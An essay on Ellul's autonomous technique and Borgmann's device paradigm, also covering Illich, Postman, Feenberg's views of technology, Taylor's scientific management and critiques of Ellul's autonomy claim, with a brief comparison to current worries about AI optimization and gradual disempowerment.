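# Autonomous technique and the device paradigm as critiques of technological society

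## Four critics and the view of technology they opposed

Autonomous technique and the device paradigm are two ideas from the philosophy of technology. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, set out the first in 1954. He argued that modern methods develop by their own rules, unguided by moral or political judgment. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann set out the second in 1984 to describe how appliances that simply deliver a result replace things that once took skill and other people's company. Ivan Illich and Neil Postman made related arguments about institutions and about culture, respectively. All four denied that modern technology is just a set of tools. Some current worries about AI sound much like theirs, which raises the question of how much of the later argument the four had already made.

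### The four authors

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) trained in law and taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. He wrote his main book, *La Technique*, between 1952 and 1954, according to Crabtree (2022), and it came out in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. As a student he had taken from Marx the idea that one force can drive a whole society. In *Technique and Control*, Elwell (2026) traces Ellul's departure from Marx partly to his observation that Soviet and capitalist economies, supposedly opposites, both pursued industrial growth regardless of the consequences. Ellul concluded that technique had replaced capitalism as the decisive force. By technique he meant every method that people devise by reason for the sake of efficiency, not only machines. It troubled him that nobody had real control over it.

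Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was an Austrian-born Catholic priest who left the active ministry and became known in the 1970s for his attacks on compulsory schooling and professional medicine. He set out the general theory behind those attacks in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), where a "tool" may be a drill, a power station or a school system. Mitcham (2023), in an essay also called *Tools for Conviviality*, explains that Illich was troubled that industrial growth helps people up to a certain level and harms them beyond it, while the professionals in charge keep citing the earlier good as a reason for more growth.

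Neil Postman (1931–2003), a critic of media and education, taught at New York University for over forty years. He wrote with a pen and owned no computer. He became known for *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), a book against television, but his main book on technology is *Technopoly* (1992). According to a summary in The New Atlantis after his death, he complained that people mistake technological progress for human progress and then look to science for a moral authority it cannot have.

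Albert Borgmann (1937–2023) grew up in Germany and taught philosophy at the University of Montana for five decades. In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), he looked at smaller matters than the others did, such as how a household gets its heat and its dinner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* uses the example of a thermostat, which supplies warmth that once required learning to build and tend a fire. Borgmann worried that a lifetime of such comfort leaves people with little that requires effort, though he did not object to sanitation or modern medicine.

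### Three views of technology

Most people hold the view that these critics opposed, without ever having argued for it. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture for undergraduates, Feenberg (2003) sorts theories of technology by two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral between ways of life or brings values of its own. The second is whether people can decide its next step or whether development follows laws that people merely carry out.

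Feenberg classifies views of technology by whether they treat it as neutral and whether they treat it as under human control. Instrumentalists accept both claims and hold that one can judge only the uses of technology. Technological determinists agree that technology is neutral but deny that people control it. They think technical advance drives history and society adapts. Substantivists reject both claims. They hold that modern technology carries values such as efficiency and power whatever anyone uses it for, and that these values displace others. Feenberg explains the difference by asking whether technology is more like money, which seems to fit into any way of life, or more like a religion, which commits people to one way of life and rules out others.

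A phone that receives work e-mail and lies on the table during a family dinner shows how the three views differ. An instrumentalist finds nothing wrong with the phone. If dinner suffers, the fault lies with the person who keeps looking at it or the manager who writes at seven in the evening, and the remedy is to switch it off. A determinist replies that cheap mobile networks were bound to lengthen the working day, that firms and families will adjust, and that anyone who switches off will fall behind. Most of the determinists Feenberg has in mind would call the adjustment progress. A substantivist thinks the household made its real choice earlier, when its members accepted that anyone may reach them at any hour. On this view, speed and availability now rank above undisturbed company, even if the evening's only message is a kind one from a grandmother.

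The fourth combination is Feenberg's own. He thinks that technology carries values but that people can choose which ones by having a say in its design. One of his examples is e-mail, which skilled users introduced to the internet although the network's designers had not planned for it.

Not everyone uses these labels consistently. Swer (2014), in *Determining technology*, describes a debate in which "determinist" covers nearly anyone who opposes instrumentalism, including Ellul. He separates a strict sense of the word, in which the state of technology and the laws of nature allow exactly one social future, from a loose one, in which technology shapes and limits what a society does. He thinks hardly anyone has ever held the strict version, so refuting it achieves little. He also observes that instrumentalists tend to study single artefacts, while their opponents study large systems in which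 it is unclear who is in control. That seems right, and it partly explains why the dispute is heated. The claim that technology is neutral is fairly plausible for a single phone, but much less so for the system of employers, networks and expectations that makes the phone hard to switch off.

One of the two answers that make up substantivism can also be true without the other. *In and Out of Control*, a philosophical paper on Ellul and Heidegger, concludes that technical processes may feed their own growth and escape control without prescribing any particular set of values. If so, Ellul needs a separate argument for each answer, because a historian who shows that nobody could have stopped a certain technology has not yet shown that it brought values with it.

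Of the four critics, only Ellul is firmly a substantivist. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* explains that, on his view, learning to use a single technique well hardly matters, because each technique has meaning only within the whole. Borgmann rejected determinism outright, since he thought people could reform their use of technology. He even granted that instrumentalism is "unassailable" case by case (nobody can object to a television that is on for news of a hurricane), but he called it short-sighted because it misses the pattern the cases form. Illich agreed with the substantivists that a tool's structure matters more than its user's intentions, and wrote that certain tools do damage whether the Mafia or a workers' commune owns them. But he also wanted politics to set limits on tools, which makes no sense unless people can control technology. Postman is the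 hardest to place. He hardly thought tools neutral, since he said that to a man with a pencil everything looks like a list, but he found the worst symptoms in people's assumptions rather than in their machines.

### Means without ends

These critiques draw on two German thinkers. Max Weber (1864–1920), a founder of sociology, described rationalization, the spread of calculation, fixed procedures, and the pursuit of efficiency into one area of life after another. Elwell places Ellul in Weber's tradition and thinks Ellul carried the idea further than anyone else.

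The philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) asked how things appear to people. Under what he called enframing, a river or a forest appears as "standing-reserve", stock held ready for use, and people come to see themselves in the same way. Borgmann, whose doctoral supervisor was a follower of Heidegger, credited him with finding the problem. Unlike Heidegger, Ellul looked for the ordinary social conditions under which technique pushes other values aside.

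The four critics share a claim about means and ends. Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist who wrote the foreword to the English edition of Ellul's book, described a civilization devoted to "the quest for continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". The critics' reasoning is roughly that people adopt a method because it serves some purpose, and the method works and spreads, bringing its own standards of success. The people in charge then base later decisions on those standards because those are what they can compare. Eventually, people pursue the original purpose only in the form the method can supply, without anyone having had to reject it.

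Illich is especially clear about the middle step of this argument, that the professionals who run a service also get to define, and keep revising, the good it exists to provide. Borgmann fits the scheme less neatly. In his account the ends look stable, since the household still wants warmth and food, while the machinery that provides them keeps changing. The household loses the cooking and the company, which people had valued as part of the meal and now treat as inconveniences in getting fed.

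An instrumentalist can reply to all four critics that people may simply prefer the quick dinner. Purposes change, and on this view, if someone gives one up willingly, nothing has displaced it. Each critic therefore has to explain why the change was not free and informed, and their explanations differ.

Ellul (1980) bases his explanation on the claim, made at the start of *The Technological System*, that "Technology has become a system". Its parts depend on one another, so a person who wants to refuse one method finds that the rest of life requires it. Illich blames scale. Hospitals or roads may serve people well until they grow past a certain size and then work against them, and by then the alternatives have gone. Postman blames a culture's beliefs, because people who think technical success is the only kind will not notice what they are giving up. For Borgmann, the loss appears only in the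 pattern of consumption that people's purchases form. Nobody has to be compelled, and each purchase is reasonable when somebody makes it.

The four critiques have different consequences. If Illich is right, a society could recover most of the lost benefit of an institution by capping its size. On Ellul's account, the cap would not hold, or the same pressure would appear elsewhere, because size was never the cause. Postman should expect two cultures with the same machines but different beliefs to fare differently. Borgmann should expect a family that cooks and eats together to recover something real even if nothing else in the country changes. Postman and Borgmann could both be right, but it is harder to see how Ellul and Illich could both be right, at least about the same institution.

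### What counts as anticipating a later worry

Two arguments about AI invite comparison with these critiques. The first concerns optimization pressure, which is how hard a process searches for options that score highly on a given measure. The worry is that a strong enough search will find options that score well but damage what the measure stood for. This is related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target.

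Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. Its proponents argue that institutions have stayed in line with human interests because they needed people to run them.

It is easy to find a sentence in Ellul or Illich that sounds like either of these worries, but the resemblance proves very little. To anticipate a later worry, an author must describe the same causes leading to the same result by the same steps. Suppose someone predicts that a bank will fail because its directors are crooks, and it then fails because all its depositors ask for their money on the same morning. The prediction came true, but its author did not anticipate the theory of bank runs, which applies to honest banks too and calls for a different remedy.

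The author must also predict the same outcome under the same conditions, which is the stricter requirement in the case of AI. Ellul wrote about factories, offices and governments full of people, and he thought those people were losing control while they still did the work. The disempowerment hypothesis concerns what happens when institutions no longer need people. A forecast about the first situation may hold for the second, but someone has to show that it does.

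Only evidence about who read whom can show whether the later writers learned anything from the earlier ones. For Illich, there is little such evidence even among philosophers of technology. In an essay first published in 1991, Mitcham counted twenty-five dissertations on Illich up to 1988, sixteen of them in education and one in philosophy. Ellul quoted Illich at length and Borgmann disputed one of his theses, but Mitcham found that most of their colleagues passed over *Tools for Conviviality*.

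Recent papers on AI products draw openly on the critics. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) uses Ellul to discuss AI scribes in healthcare, *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025) applies Illich to chatbots, and *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses Borgmann to describe what happens to writing when AI replaces the keyboard. However, *Convivial Fabrication* (2026) reports that researchers on human-computer interaction have taken up Illich "only occasionally". This evidence is about people who write on particular AI tools, and it doesn't show where the arguments about optimization and disempowerment came from.

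If AI researchers reached Ellul's mechanism without having read him, their agreement is stronger evidence for it than if they had taken it from him, because they arrived at it independently. A lack of influence would therefore not count against the critics.

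## What Ellul meant by technique

The International Jacques Ellul Society translates the French title of Ellul's book as "Technique, the Stake of the Century". The English title, *The Technological Society*, suggests a book about machines, and Ellul added a note to the reader to warn against that reading. In the note, he defined technique as all the methods, in "every field" of human activity, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for their time.

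This definition excludes methods that nobody arrived at by reasoning. A farmer who sows on a certain saint's day because his father did may have a good method, but it isn't technique in this sense. "Absolute efficiency" limits technique to the best method known at the time, so a method no longer qualifies once somebody improves on it. "Every field" includes offices, armies, advertising and sport as well as factories. Ellul considered the machine the purest form of technique, since a machine is nothing but method, but he thought people had mistaken this clearest example for the whole.

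Ellul found other definitions too narrow. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss described technique as a set of mostly manual, traditional movements directed at a known end. This fits a potter's work but excludes the work of a planning office, which is neither manual nor traditional. The economist Jean Fourastié tied technical progress to getting more output from the same labour or raw material, which leaves out methods that produce no goods, such as propaganda.

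### From operation to phenomenon

People have always used methods. To explain what changed, Ellul distinguished the technical operation from the technical phenomenon. An operation is any work done by a certain method to get a result, from splitting a flint to programming a computer. The phenomenon appears when people apply reason and consciousness to their operations.

In Ellul's account, people first use reason to find ways of doing a task beyond the customary ones. They then measure what each way achieves and keep the one that achieves most. He used "consciousness" to mean people's awareness of what this procedure has gained. Once they see the advantage in one trade, they try the same approach in others. He called the combined result of reason and consciousness the search for "the one best means" in every field.

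The work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, shows both steps. Around 1900, labourers at the Bethlehem Steel works in Pennsylvania used one shovel for everything, so a load weighed about 3.5 pounds for fine coal and 38 pounds for ore. This shovelling, which the men did in their own ways, was an operation. Taylor's assistants varied the load, recorded how much a good worker moved in a day, and found that he moved the most with about 21 pounds per shovelful. The company then issued a different shovel for each material. By Taylor's own account in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the average rose from 16 tons a day per man to 59, and 140 men did work that had taken 400 to 600. Within a few years, managers were also looking for the most efficient ways to lay bricks, handle letters and teach school lessons.

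### Why he thought modern technique was new

Ellul acknowledged that Roman engineers and medieval millwrights also looked for better methods, but he claimed that older societies confined technique in four ways that no longer apply.

In Ellul's account, earlier societies applied technique in only a few fields, and even there it was seldom the main concern. They also had few means and made little effort to perfect them. A craftsman made up for a poor tool with skill, whereas a modern engineer would redesign the tool. Techniques stayed local because each was bound up with the customs of the people who used it, and they spread slowly, if at all. People could also choose between several methods on grounds of beauty or tradition, or live largely outside the techniques of the day as a hermit or mystic.

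Ellul thought that five conditions came together in the eighteenth century and removed these limits. Inventions had accumulated over several centuries without a major interruption, so later inventors had many parts and partial solutions to combine. A growing population had needs that the old methods couldn't meet. The economy was stable enough for people to define a problem and work on it, yet flexible enough to adopt the solution.

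Ellul gives the most weight to the fourth condition, social plasticity. Religious and social taboos against disturbing the existing order had weakened, and so had the groups that used to stand between a person and the state, such as the guild, the village and the extended family. The French Revolution abolished the guilds in 1791, and in England, enclosure pushed people off the land. A weaver without a guild to help him resist a new loom goes where the work is.

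Ellul's last condition was a clear technical intention, by which he meant that whole classes of people consciously wanted technical progress. States wanted it for power and the middle class for profit. Workers, who had smashed machines, later came to support it too. Ellul gave Marx much of the credit for this change, because Marx taught them to blame the owners and not the machinery.

It is hard to know how much this list explains, because Ellul fitted it to one transformation after the event and the eighteenth century cannot be rerun to test it. Japan industrialized from the 1870s without a comparable incubation of its own, though Ellul could answer that it imported the results of Europe's. If technique needed a rising population and a broken-up society to get going, then things outside technique once determined whether it grew, an implication Ellul might not have welcomed. Any claim that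 technique now follows only its own rules must therefore be about what it later became.

### Five traits, and one method that shows them

Ellul listed six traits of modern technique. The sixth, autonomy, is the most disputed, so it needs separate discussion, but most of the argument for it comes from the other five.

Ellul argued that once calculation and practice show one method to be the most efficient, people adopt it without making a choice, which he called *automatism*. He compared this to arithmetic, where nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. He also gave the example of surgeons becoming able to perform a new operation, where no one deliberates about whether surgery should include it. He went as far as saying that the human being merely registers which technique gives the best result, which means that the people in charge have nothing left to decide.

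Taylor's figures had roughly this effect. A manager who has seen 59 tons set beside 16 will need an unusual reason to go back to the old shovels. Workers, however, had reasons to object. In 1911, moulders at the government arsenal in Watertown, Massachusetts, walked out when a civilian specialist in Taylor's methods timed one of them with a stopwatch. Congress held hearings and barred the use of army funds for time study from 1915 until 1949, while private firms went on timing their workers. So refusal was possible where a legislature funded the work and no competitor could take the arsenal's business. Ellul noted that capitalists, too, sometimes hold back a better machine because they have not yet recovered the cost of the old one, and he counted this as an outside brake on technique. That argument is risky, because if every adoption confirms automatism and every refusal is treated as a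 brake, no case could count against it.

*Self-augmentation* is the way technique grows. Ellul observed that technique now advances mainly through small improvements by thousands of people, rather than through great inventors. These improvements add up until almost anyone competent could take a larger step. His first law of this growth is that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization. His second is that it tends to be geometric, so each period multiplies the stock of techniques instead of adding a fixed amount. His example was the internal combustion engine, which made possible the car and the submarine, each of which required further techniques.

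The second law assumes that new techniques come from combining existing ones. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair were equally likely to produce something useful, growth would be even faster than geometric. If most pairs produced nothing, or if the easy ones were used up first, growth would be slower. Ellul didn't count the pairs or the successes, so his "law" is a guess about how often combinations produce something useful. The same guess matters wherever a technique helps produce its successor, as when developers use AI to build AI.

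Ellul's second source of growth is that techniques create problems, which people then solve with more technique. Time study is a good example. Someone had to work out each task in advance, so Taylor's followers set up planning departments, with instruction cards and specialized foremen. Workers grew tired and resentful, so firms hired psychologists to study fatigue and morale. Time study also fits the first law. Once a planning department has taken over the knowledge of how to do a job, and a generation of workers has learned only its own fragment, the firm can't simply return to the old way, because the people who knew it have left.

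*Monism* is the claim that all techniques form a single whole with the same basic features. Ellul thought that organizing an office and building an aircraft have certain features in common, just as a radio and an engine work by some of the same principles. He concluded from this that nobody can keep the good techniques and discard the bad. For example, he argued that the police must be able to watch everybody to be sure of catching criminals, so general surveillance results from doing police work well, not from misusing police methods.

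Taylor's method shows this sameness clearly. William Henry Leffingwell's *Scientific Office Management* (1917) applied to clerks and typists what Taylor had done with labourers: divide the task into movements, time them, drop the useless ones, and standardise the rest. The procedure is the same whether the material is ore or paper. The moral conclusion is less certain. A hospital may use time study to shorten the wait for an ambulance without also using it to speed up its nurses, and Ellul would have to show why the first use leads to the second.

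The fourth trait is the *linking together of techniques*. Techniques multiply through self-augmentation, and they also come to depend on one another. Ellul's example was English textiles. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster than spinners could supply them, which created a demand for the spinning jenny. Yarn then piled up faster than weavers could use it, and the power loom followed. Large textile factories then needed better transport, banks that could raise large sums, and cities to house the workers.

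Something similar happened at Bethlehem, where Taylor and a colleague developed a steel that could cut metal at much higher speeds. Existing machine tools could not make full use of it. Machinists could not work out the best combination of speed and feed by judgment, so Taylor's associate Carl Barth designed slide rules to calculate it. A shop that bought only the steel would have gained little. This trait is the most persuasive of the five because it needs no claim about anyone's state of mind, only that a person who has accepted one technique has a practical reason to accept the next.

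*Universalism*, the last of the five, is both geographical and qualitative. Technique spreads to every country, through trade and war, and to every activity within each country. Earlier techniques belonged to a particular civilization, whereas Ellul thought modern ones impose much the same procedures on societies that share nothing else. Lenin, for example, condemned Taylor's system in 1914 as a way of enslaving people to machines, but in 1918, when he had an economy to run, he urged Soviet industry to study and adopt it.

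Schools provide an example of the qualitative side. In 1913, Frank Spaulding, the superintendent of schools in Newton, Massachusetts, told other administrators how he compared subjects by cost. His unit was the "pupil-recitation", one pupil attending one lesson. A dollar bought 5.9 of these in Greek and 23.8 in French. Spaulding admitted he knew nothing about the absolute value of either, but concluded that Newton should buy no more Greek at that price.

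This seems to support universalism but weaken the case for automatism. According to Raymond Callahan's history *Education and the Cult of Efficiency* (1962), superintendents took up business methods largely because the press and local businessmen were accusing them of waste and could get them fired. The methods spread even though nobody had shown that pupils learned more, whereas on Ellul's account a method spreads because it has been shown to be superior.

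### Efficient at what?

Spaulding's sums also show a difficulty in the definition. Efficiency is the ratio of output to input, so it can't be calculated until someone decides what to count as each. Greek is inefficient if the output is attendance, but it might do well if the output were the ability to read Homer, and Spaulding's figures can't settle which of these a school is for. Taylor likewise measured shovelling in tons per man per day. If he had counted injuries per ton, or the years a man could keep up the pace, he might have chosen a different method.

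The objection, then, is that "absolute efficiency" means nothing until someone picks a measure. We can say that four is greater than three, but not that four metres is greater or less than three kilograms. The exception is a method that does at least as well as its rivals on every measure anyone cares about, and better on at least one, because it is best whichever measure a person prefers. Some of Ellul's examples come close to this. Few people would want surgeons to give up sterile instruments for any purpose. Most decisions about factories and schools are different, because a gain on one measure means a loss on another.

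Ellul was partly aware of the problem. He said that reason narrows many means down to one by selecting those best suited to the desired end, so an end must come first. Merton made this plainer in his foreword by describing technique as "any complex of standardized means for attaining a predetermined result". His wording omits the word "absolute" and implies that somebody has determined the result.

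The best reply in the book is Ellul's claim that specialists now choose the means, because only they can do the calculations, and that the choice is less and less a matter of personal preference. One could add that the specialists in a field share a measure, usually one that is easy to count, that they learned it in training, and that it doesn't feel like a choice to them. Linking then makes the measure hard to change, since a school that stopped reporting cost per pupil would have trouble with the board that compares schools by cost. In that case, "absolute" would describe how the decision looks to the people making it.

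This reply preserves a useful but weaker, conditional version of Ellul's automatism. Where people have settled on a measure, and their pay or survival depends on it, they will adopt whatever scores best with little further thought. That is plausible, and the steel works example supports it. But choosing the measure is then a decision like any other. The Watertown moulders disputed whether speed should govern the work, not whether the stopwatch was accurate, and for a few decades they and their allies won. To show that such disputes are hopeless, Ellul would need an argument that techniques also determine the measures by which people judge them. He had examples of this but no general proof, and the school case suggests that frightened officials may be the ones who set the measures.

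### Whether the concept is too broad

Another complaint is that the word "technique" covers too much. The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Adaptation of Human Beings to the Technical Milieu* (2017), a sympathetic account, calls it "an expansive term" that includes far more than technology even in its widest sense. Ellul used it for physical equipment, ways of organizing people, and the habit of mind that values calculation and control. Critics say that if engines, filing systems and attitudes are all technique, the claim that technique shapes society has little content.

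The concept is broad, but it does exclude custom, improvisation, contemplation, and work that a person does slowly because she enjoys it. Ellul could also answer that this breadth is his discovery. If the same procedure turns up in a foundry, an office and a school, one word should cover all three, and a historian who studied only machines would miss the connection.

Ellul's broad definition also served his argument. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference to which he sent a long essay but which he did not attend. The editor of the conference papers held that people could avoid disaster by using reason to control technology. Ellul doubted that such control was still possible, and the participants argued over his claims. The editor's proposal is sensible if technique means only machines, because the planners' methods are then separate from what they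 are trying to control. Ellul's definition includes those methods, so a committee that tries to manage technology with forecasts and cost comparisons adds to the technique it meant to restrain.

The breadth of the term is a problem when it is used to explain causes. If someone asks why Newton's schools began to price their Greek lessons, the answer "technique" could mean that accounting methods had improved, that administrators believed in them, or that a school board demanded figures. A town that wanted to keep its Greek teacher would need to know which of these causes was at work. Using one name for all three hides the difference, and it makes the explanation nearly circular, since the spread of technique is then attributed to technique.

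## The claim that technique is autonomous

Critics of autonomy, the sixth trait of technique on Ellul's list, often attack a claim he did not make. Calling technique autonomous may mean that it has a will, or that it follows its own rules of selection, so that people adopt and drop methods on technical grounds, whatever else they believe. The strongest meaning is that no outside judgment can redirect it in practice.

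Languages show how much these meanings differ. French has no will, yet its pronunciation changed over the centuries in regular patterns that no speaker chose. Deliberate attempts to redirect a language sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Turkey's government replaced the Arabic script with a Latin one within months in 1928, whereas French officials have had little success in getting people to write *courriel* instead of *mail*.

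Ellul rejected the claim that technique has a will, and his argument did not need it. "The system has no intention and no objective. It merely rolls along," he wrote in *The Technological System*, published in French in 1977 and in English in 1980. People do all the inventing and building, mostly with good motives. But in the same book he calls technology an "organism" that "maps its own route", which is absurd if taken literally. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner quotes George Kateb, who scoffed at the idea that machines would develop "a volition of their own" and make servants of their makers. Kateb's complaint is fair, but it does not apply to the other two meanings, both of which Ellul asserted.

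### What he claimed about economics, politics, morality and science

*The Technological Society* states the claim strongly. In passages quoted by The New Atlantis, Ellul wrote that technique "elicits and conditions social, political, and economic change" and "tolerates no judgment from without". He thought industry and the military had adopted automation because it had become possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. By 1977 he was complaining that readers had taken him to mean absolute independence. He compared technique to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it likes among other states but is still not a colony.

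In the later book, he granted that a shortage of money can hold a technique back and that investment can speed it up. He denied only that the economy ever determines or provokes technical progress. As evidence that technique leads the economy, he noted that American exports rose by an average of 4 per cent in 1967, while computer exports rose by 58 per cent. These figures show that foreign customers wanted computers, but they don't explain why Americans had developed them.

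*Technique and Control* argues that Ellul plays down how much governments and firms stimulate invention. The Allies' need for accurate ballistic calculations for their artillery during the Second World War led to ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The US Department of Defense later built the network that grew into the internet. Ellul could reply that electronic valves and counting circuits already existed, so the war only determined when someone would combine them. That is partly right, but when and why a machine was built is much of what historians want to explain.

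Ellul admitted that governments intervene all the time, but he claimed that technicians shape the decisions beforehand and that a state, which lives by power, can choose only what increases power. He thought that when politicians do overrule technicians for political reasons, the result is generally disastrous. His examples include the choice of one type of nuclear reactor and the preference for oil over coal. These examples weaken his case. Even if the results were as bad as he thought, politicians still changed the direction of technique, and a country's choice of fuel shapes its power stations and its foreign policy for decades.

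Ellul qualified his claim of autonomy least when he discussed morality. In his view, technicians do not accept moral judgments on their work and will not stop because of them, and technique even produces its own morality, in which precision, seriousness and hard work are virtues. He claimed much less autonomy from science. He agreed with the philosopher Gilbert Simondon that technical objects could go on improving for a long time without new basic research. But he rejected the historian Alexandre Koyré's view that technology is independent of science, arguing that modern techniques need theory just as modern experiments need instruments.

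### The argument in four premises

Ellul never laid out the case for autonomy in steps, but his two books supply the parts of an argument:

1. Firms, armies and states compete, and those with more efficient methods outgrow or defeat the others.
2. Methods depend on one another, so anyone who takes up one method needs others and cannot easily drop any of them.
3. The people who formally decide rely on technicians to tell them what the options are.
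4. People's values gradually adapt to what works.

The conclusion is that no judgment from outside technique can redirect it for long. Rivalry alone would not establish this, because a community might accept defeat for the sake of something it valued more. Interlocking makes that choice much harder, because the community has to give up far more than one convenience. A community that depends on technicians may never hear of an alternative, and it no longer wants one once its values have adapted to technique.

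### Does rivalry select the most efficient method?

Rivalry can spread a method without anyone wanting it to spread. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and a better method lets one grow by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 7 per cent. After twenty-five years, the first firm is twice as large, and two-thirds of their combined work follows the better method, even if no manager in either firm has changed his mind. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg on a similar process between countries, in which the nations that combined science with industry became so strong that others had to do the same, even where their traditions did not incline them to it.

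The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker challenged this premise in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Like Ellul's "absolute efficiency", "best" depends on what people want the machine for. Their main case was the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men enjoyed the risk of riding bicycles with a huge front wheel, but many women and older men considered them unsafe. Makers of air-filled tyres first offered them as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at the tyres until riders using them began to win races. The tyres then became popular as a way to go faster.

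The bicycle's history shows that technical merit alone did not determine the modern design. But the last stage of that history is consistent with the conditional version of Ellul's automatism, because racers already agreed on speed as the measure and dropped their objections to the pneumatic tyre once it proved faster.

Interlocking can keep a less efficient method in use. *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* (Lovasz, 2023) mentions the QWERTY keyboard, whose designers arranged the keys to prevent typewriters from jamming rather than for speed. Economists dispute how much the layout slows typing. Still, a rival would need a large advantage to displace it, because people have learned QWERTY and manufacturers build for them. Ellul's first two premises therefore conflict. Both suggest that an individual typist has little choice, but under rivalry the best method should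 win, while under interlocking the established one should.

### Interlocking methods and "Frankenstein's monster"

Ellul borrowed examples of interlocking from the ecologist Edward Goldsmith. A farmer who has used chemical fertilizer has to go on using it, and a town whose clean rivers depend on purification plants has to keep the plants running. Ellul inferred from many such ties that techniques form a single system with a direction of its own.

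Several critics think this inference relies on reification, the treatment of an abstraction as a thing that acts. Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the paper that Ellul sent to the 1962 Santa Barbara conference. But according to The New Atlantis, he complained that Ellul had made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". The complaint has some force, since all the firms in an economy depend on one another, yet nobody concludes from this that the economy has a goal of its own.

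Ellul answered that people create this autonomy when they treat technology as the highest authority, and that it does not come from a struggle between "two personified divinities, Morality and Technology". One can defend him further with the example of a traffic jam, which moves backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. No driver intends the backward movement, and it is a fact about the jam rather than any one car. It is not a mistake to describe it this way, because the movement can be traced to drivers braking when the car in front brakes.

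This suggests checking Ellul's sentences by rewriting each one with people as its subject. The claim about rivalry still holds, as the two growing firms show. His statement that technology "cannot accept any previous limit" holds up poorly. The people who would have to refuse the limit are engineers and their employers, and they accept limits every day, such as building codes and the cost of insurance.

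### Who decides

In arguing that decision-makers are dependent, Ellul drew partly on a 1975 article by the French scientist Robert Lattès. Lattès wanted citizens to take part in energy decisions and listed seven questions they would first need to answer. Ellul replied that energy is one issue among dozens and that nobody has time to study them all. Even a citizen who did the reading would find that the experts contradict one another, so Ellul concluded that "the more informed the citizen, the less he can participate."

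His point about time is convincing, but his point about disagreement counts against his argument. If the leading experts contradict one another, technical reasoning has not produced an answer, and somebody has to choose on other grounds. Citizens may be as entitled to make that choice as anyone.

Ellul was even harsher about the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had argued that the direction of technical progress depends on public investment and that public discussion could therefore bring it under control. Ellul called the analysis superficial and the proposal a pious hope. He asked who the "one" was that would hand technology over to the citizens. He also asked everyone who expected the state to master technology whether they had ever seen a state that represented the general interest, knew everything and did not abuse its power. Specialists would have to staff such a state, he argued,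 so people who said they hated technocracy were asking for more of it.

The question is a good one, but it does not refute Habermas. Ellul himself cites figures that put the state's share of basic research funding at 65 per cent in the United States and 64 per cent in France, and somebody decides how to spend that money. Ellul replies that a state that pays for research becomes part of the technical system and takes on its requirements. That may be true of missile programmes, but it is less obvious for a ministry that pays for national parks, and Ellul offers no survey of what governments buy.

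Other critics accept that most people have lost control but deny that technique has gained it. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of American military spending, who wrote that "Men may be captives, but only of other men". Melman wanted readers to find the senior officials who ordered the weapons, and he thought talk of runaway technology would discourage them from looking.

Winner illustrates the danger with Albert Speer, who ran Hitler's armaments production and blamed the scale of the regime's crimes partly on modern technology. Winner rejects this excuse. An account of autonomous technique must allow that people like Speer had more choice than they later admitted. Ellul's account can do this only if dependence on technicians is a matter of degree.

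### Whether values adapt to what works

Ellul thought the biologist Jacques Monod had unintentionally acknowledged the adaptation of values to technique. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France in 1967, Monod said that modern people were anxious because they clung to values that science had undermined, and he urged them to adopt an "ethics of knowledge". Ellul objected that scientists always apply their knowledge, so the new ethics would really be an ethics of technique. He also cited a 1961 French education ministry survey of students at the elite scientific schools. Almost all saw no value in philosophy, and they thought French lessons were useful for writing reports.

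Neither piece of evidence shows that people's values had changed, as Ellul's argument requires. Monod was recommending new values because most people had not adopted them. The survey asked students who had chosen science, and it had no figures for an earlier generation to compare them with.

Ellul also mentions that French courts refused to allow certain medical experiments even when the subject consented. He cites this to show that doctors resented the law for obstructing progress. But the courts had imposed a moral limit on a technique from outside, and the doctors' resentment suggests that the limit worked.

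Ellul is more persuasive about legitimacy. He observed that people used to justify what they did by appealing to something higher, but now often appeal only to the fact that it works. The forecast that "you can't stop progress" serves as advice to join in. In his view, the technical system can progress only if it is autonomous, and people grant it that autonomy by accepting it as legitimate. This admission is important because if autonomy depends on people's acceptance, they could in principle withdraw that acceptance, and whether they do is a historical and political question.

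### The lack of feedback

*The Technological System* adds an argument that relies much less on rivalry. Ellul defined feedback as a correction that changes a process at its source. He contrasted it with compensation, which deals with the bad effects and leaves the source alone. For example, a doctor who prescribes a second drug for the side effects of the first is compensating, while one who reconsiders the first prescription is correcting at the source. Ellul thought technique produces plenty of compensation and no feedback.

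His main example was housing. Builders had followed the most economical technical standards, and the social and psychological results were terrible. They still kept building the same kind of housing for twenty years, because so many decisions and so much equipment already depended on it.

According to Ellul, this happens because the system uses information about itself, such as costs and breakdowns, but does not take in qualitative information from outside, such as whether the tenants are lonely. He thought that people in traditional societies could judge results against a shared religion or worldview. Computers could record much of the missing information, but someone who has grown up within the system and learned its standards would still have to apply it to the decision.

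Ellul thought that technique could probably solve even problems as large as pollution and unemployment, because engineers and planners can state them in technical terms. But he thought it could not remedy the loss of natural rhythms or people's weakening capacity for moral judgment.

*Technique and Control* applies Ellul's account to the algorithms that select what people see on social media. These algorithms adapt to clicks and time spent on the platform, which are data about the platform's own operation. The data do not include whether people were later glad to have spent that time.

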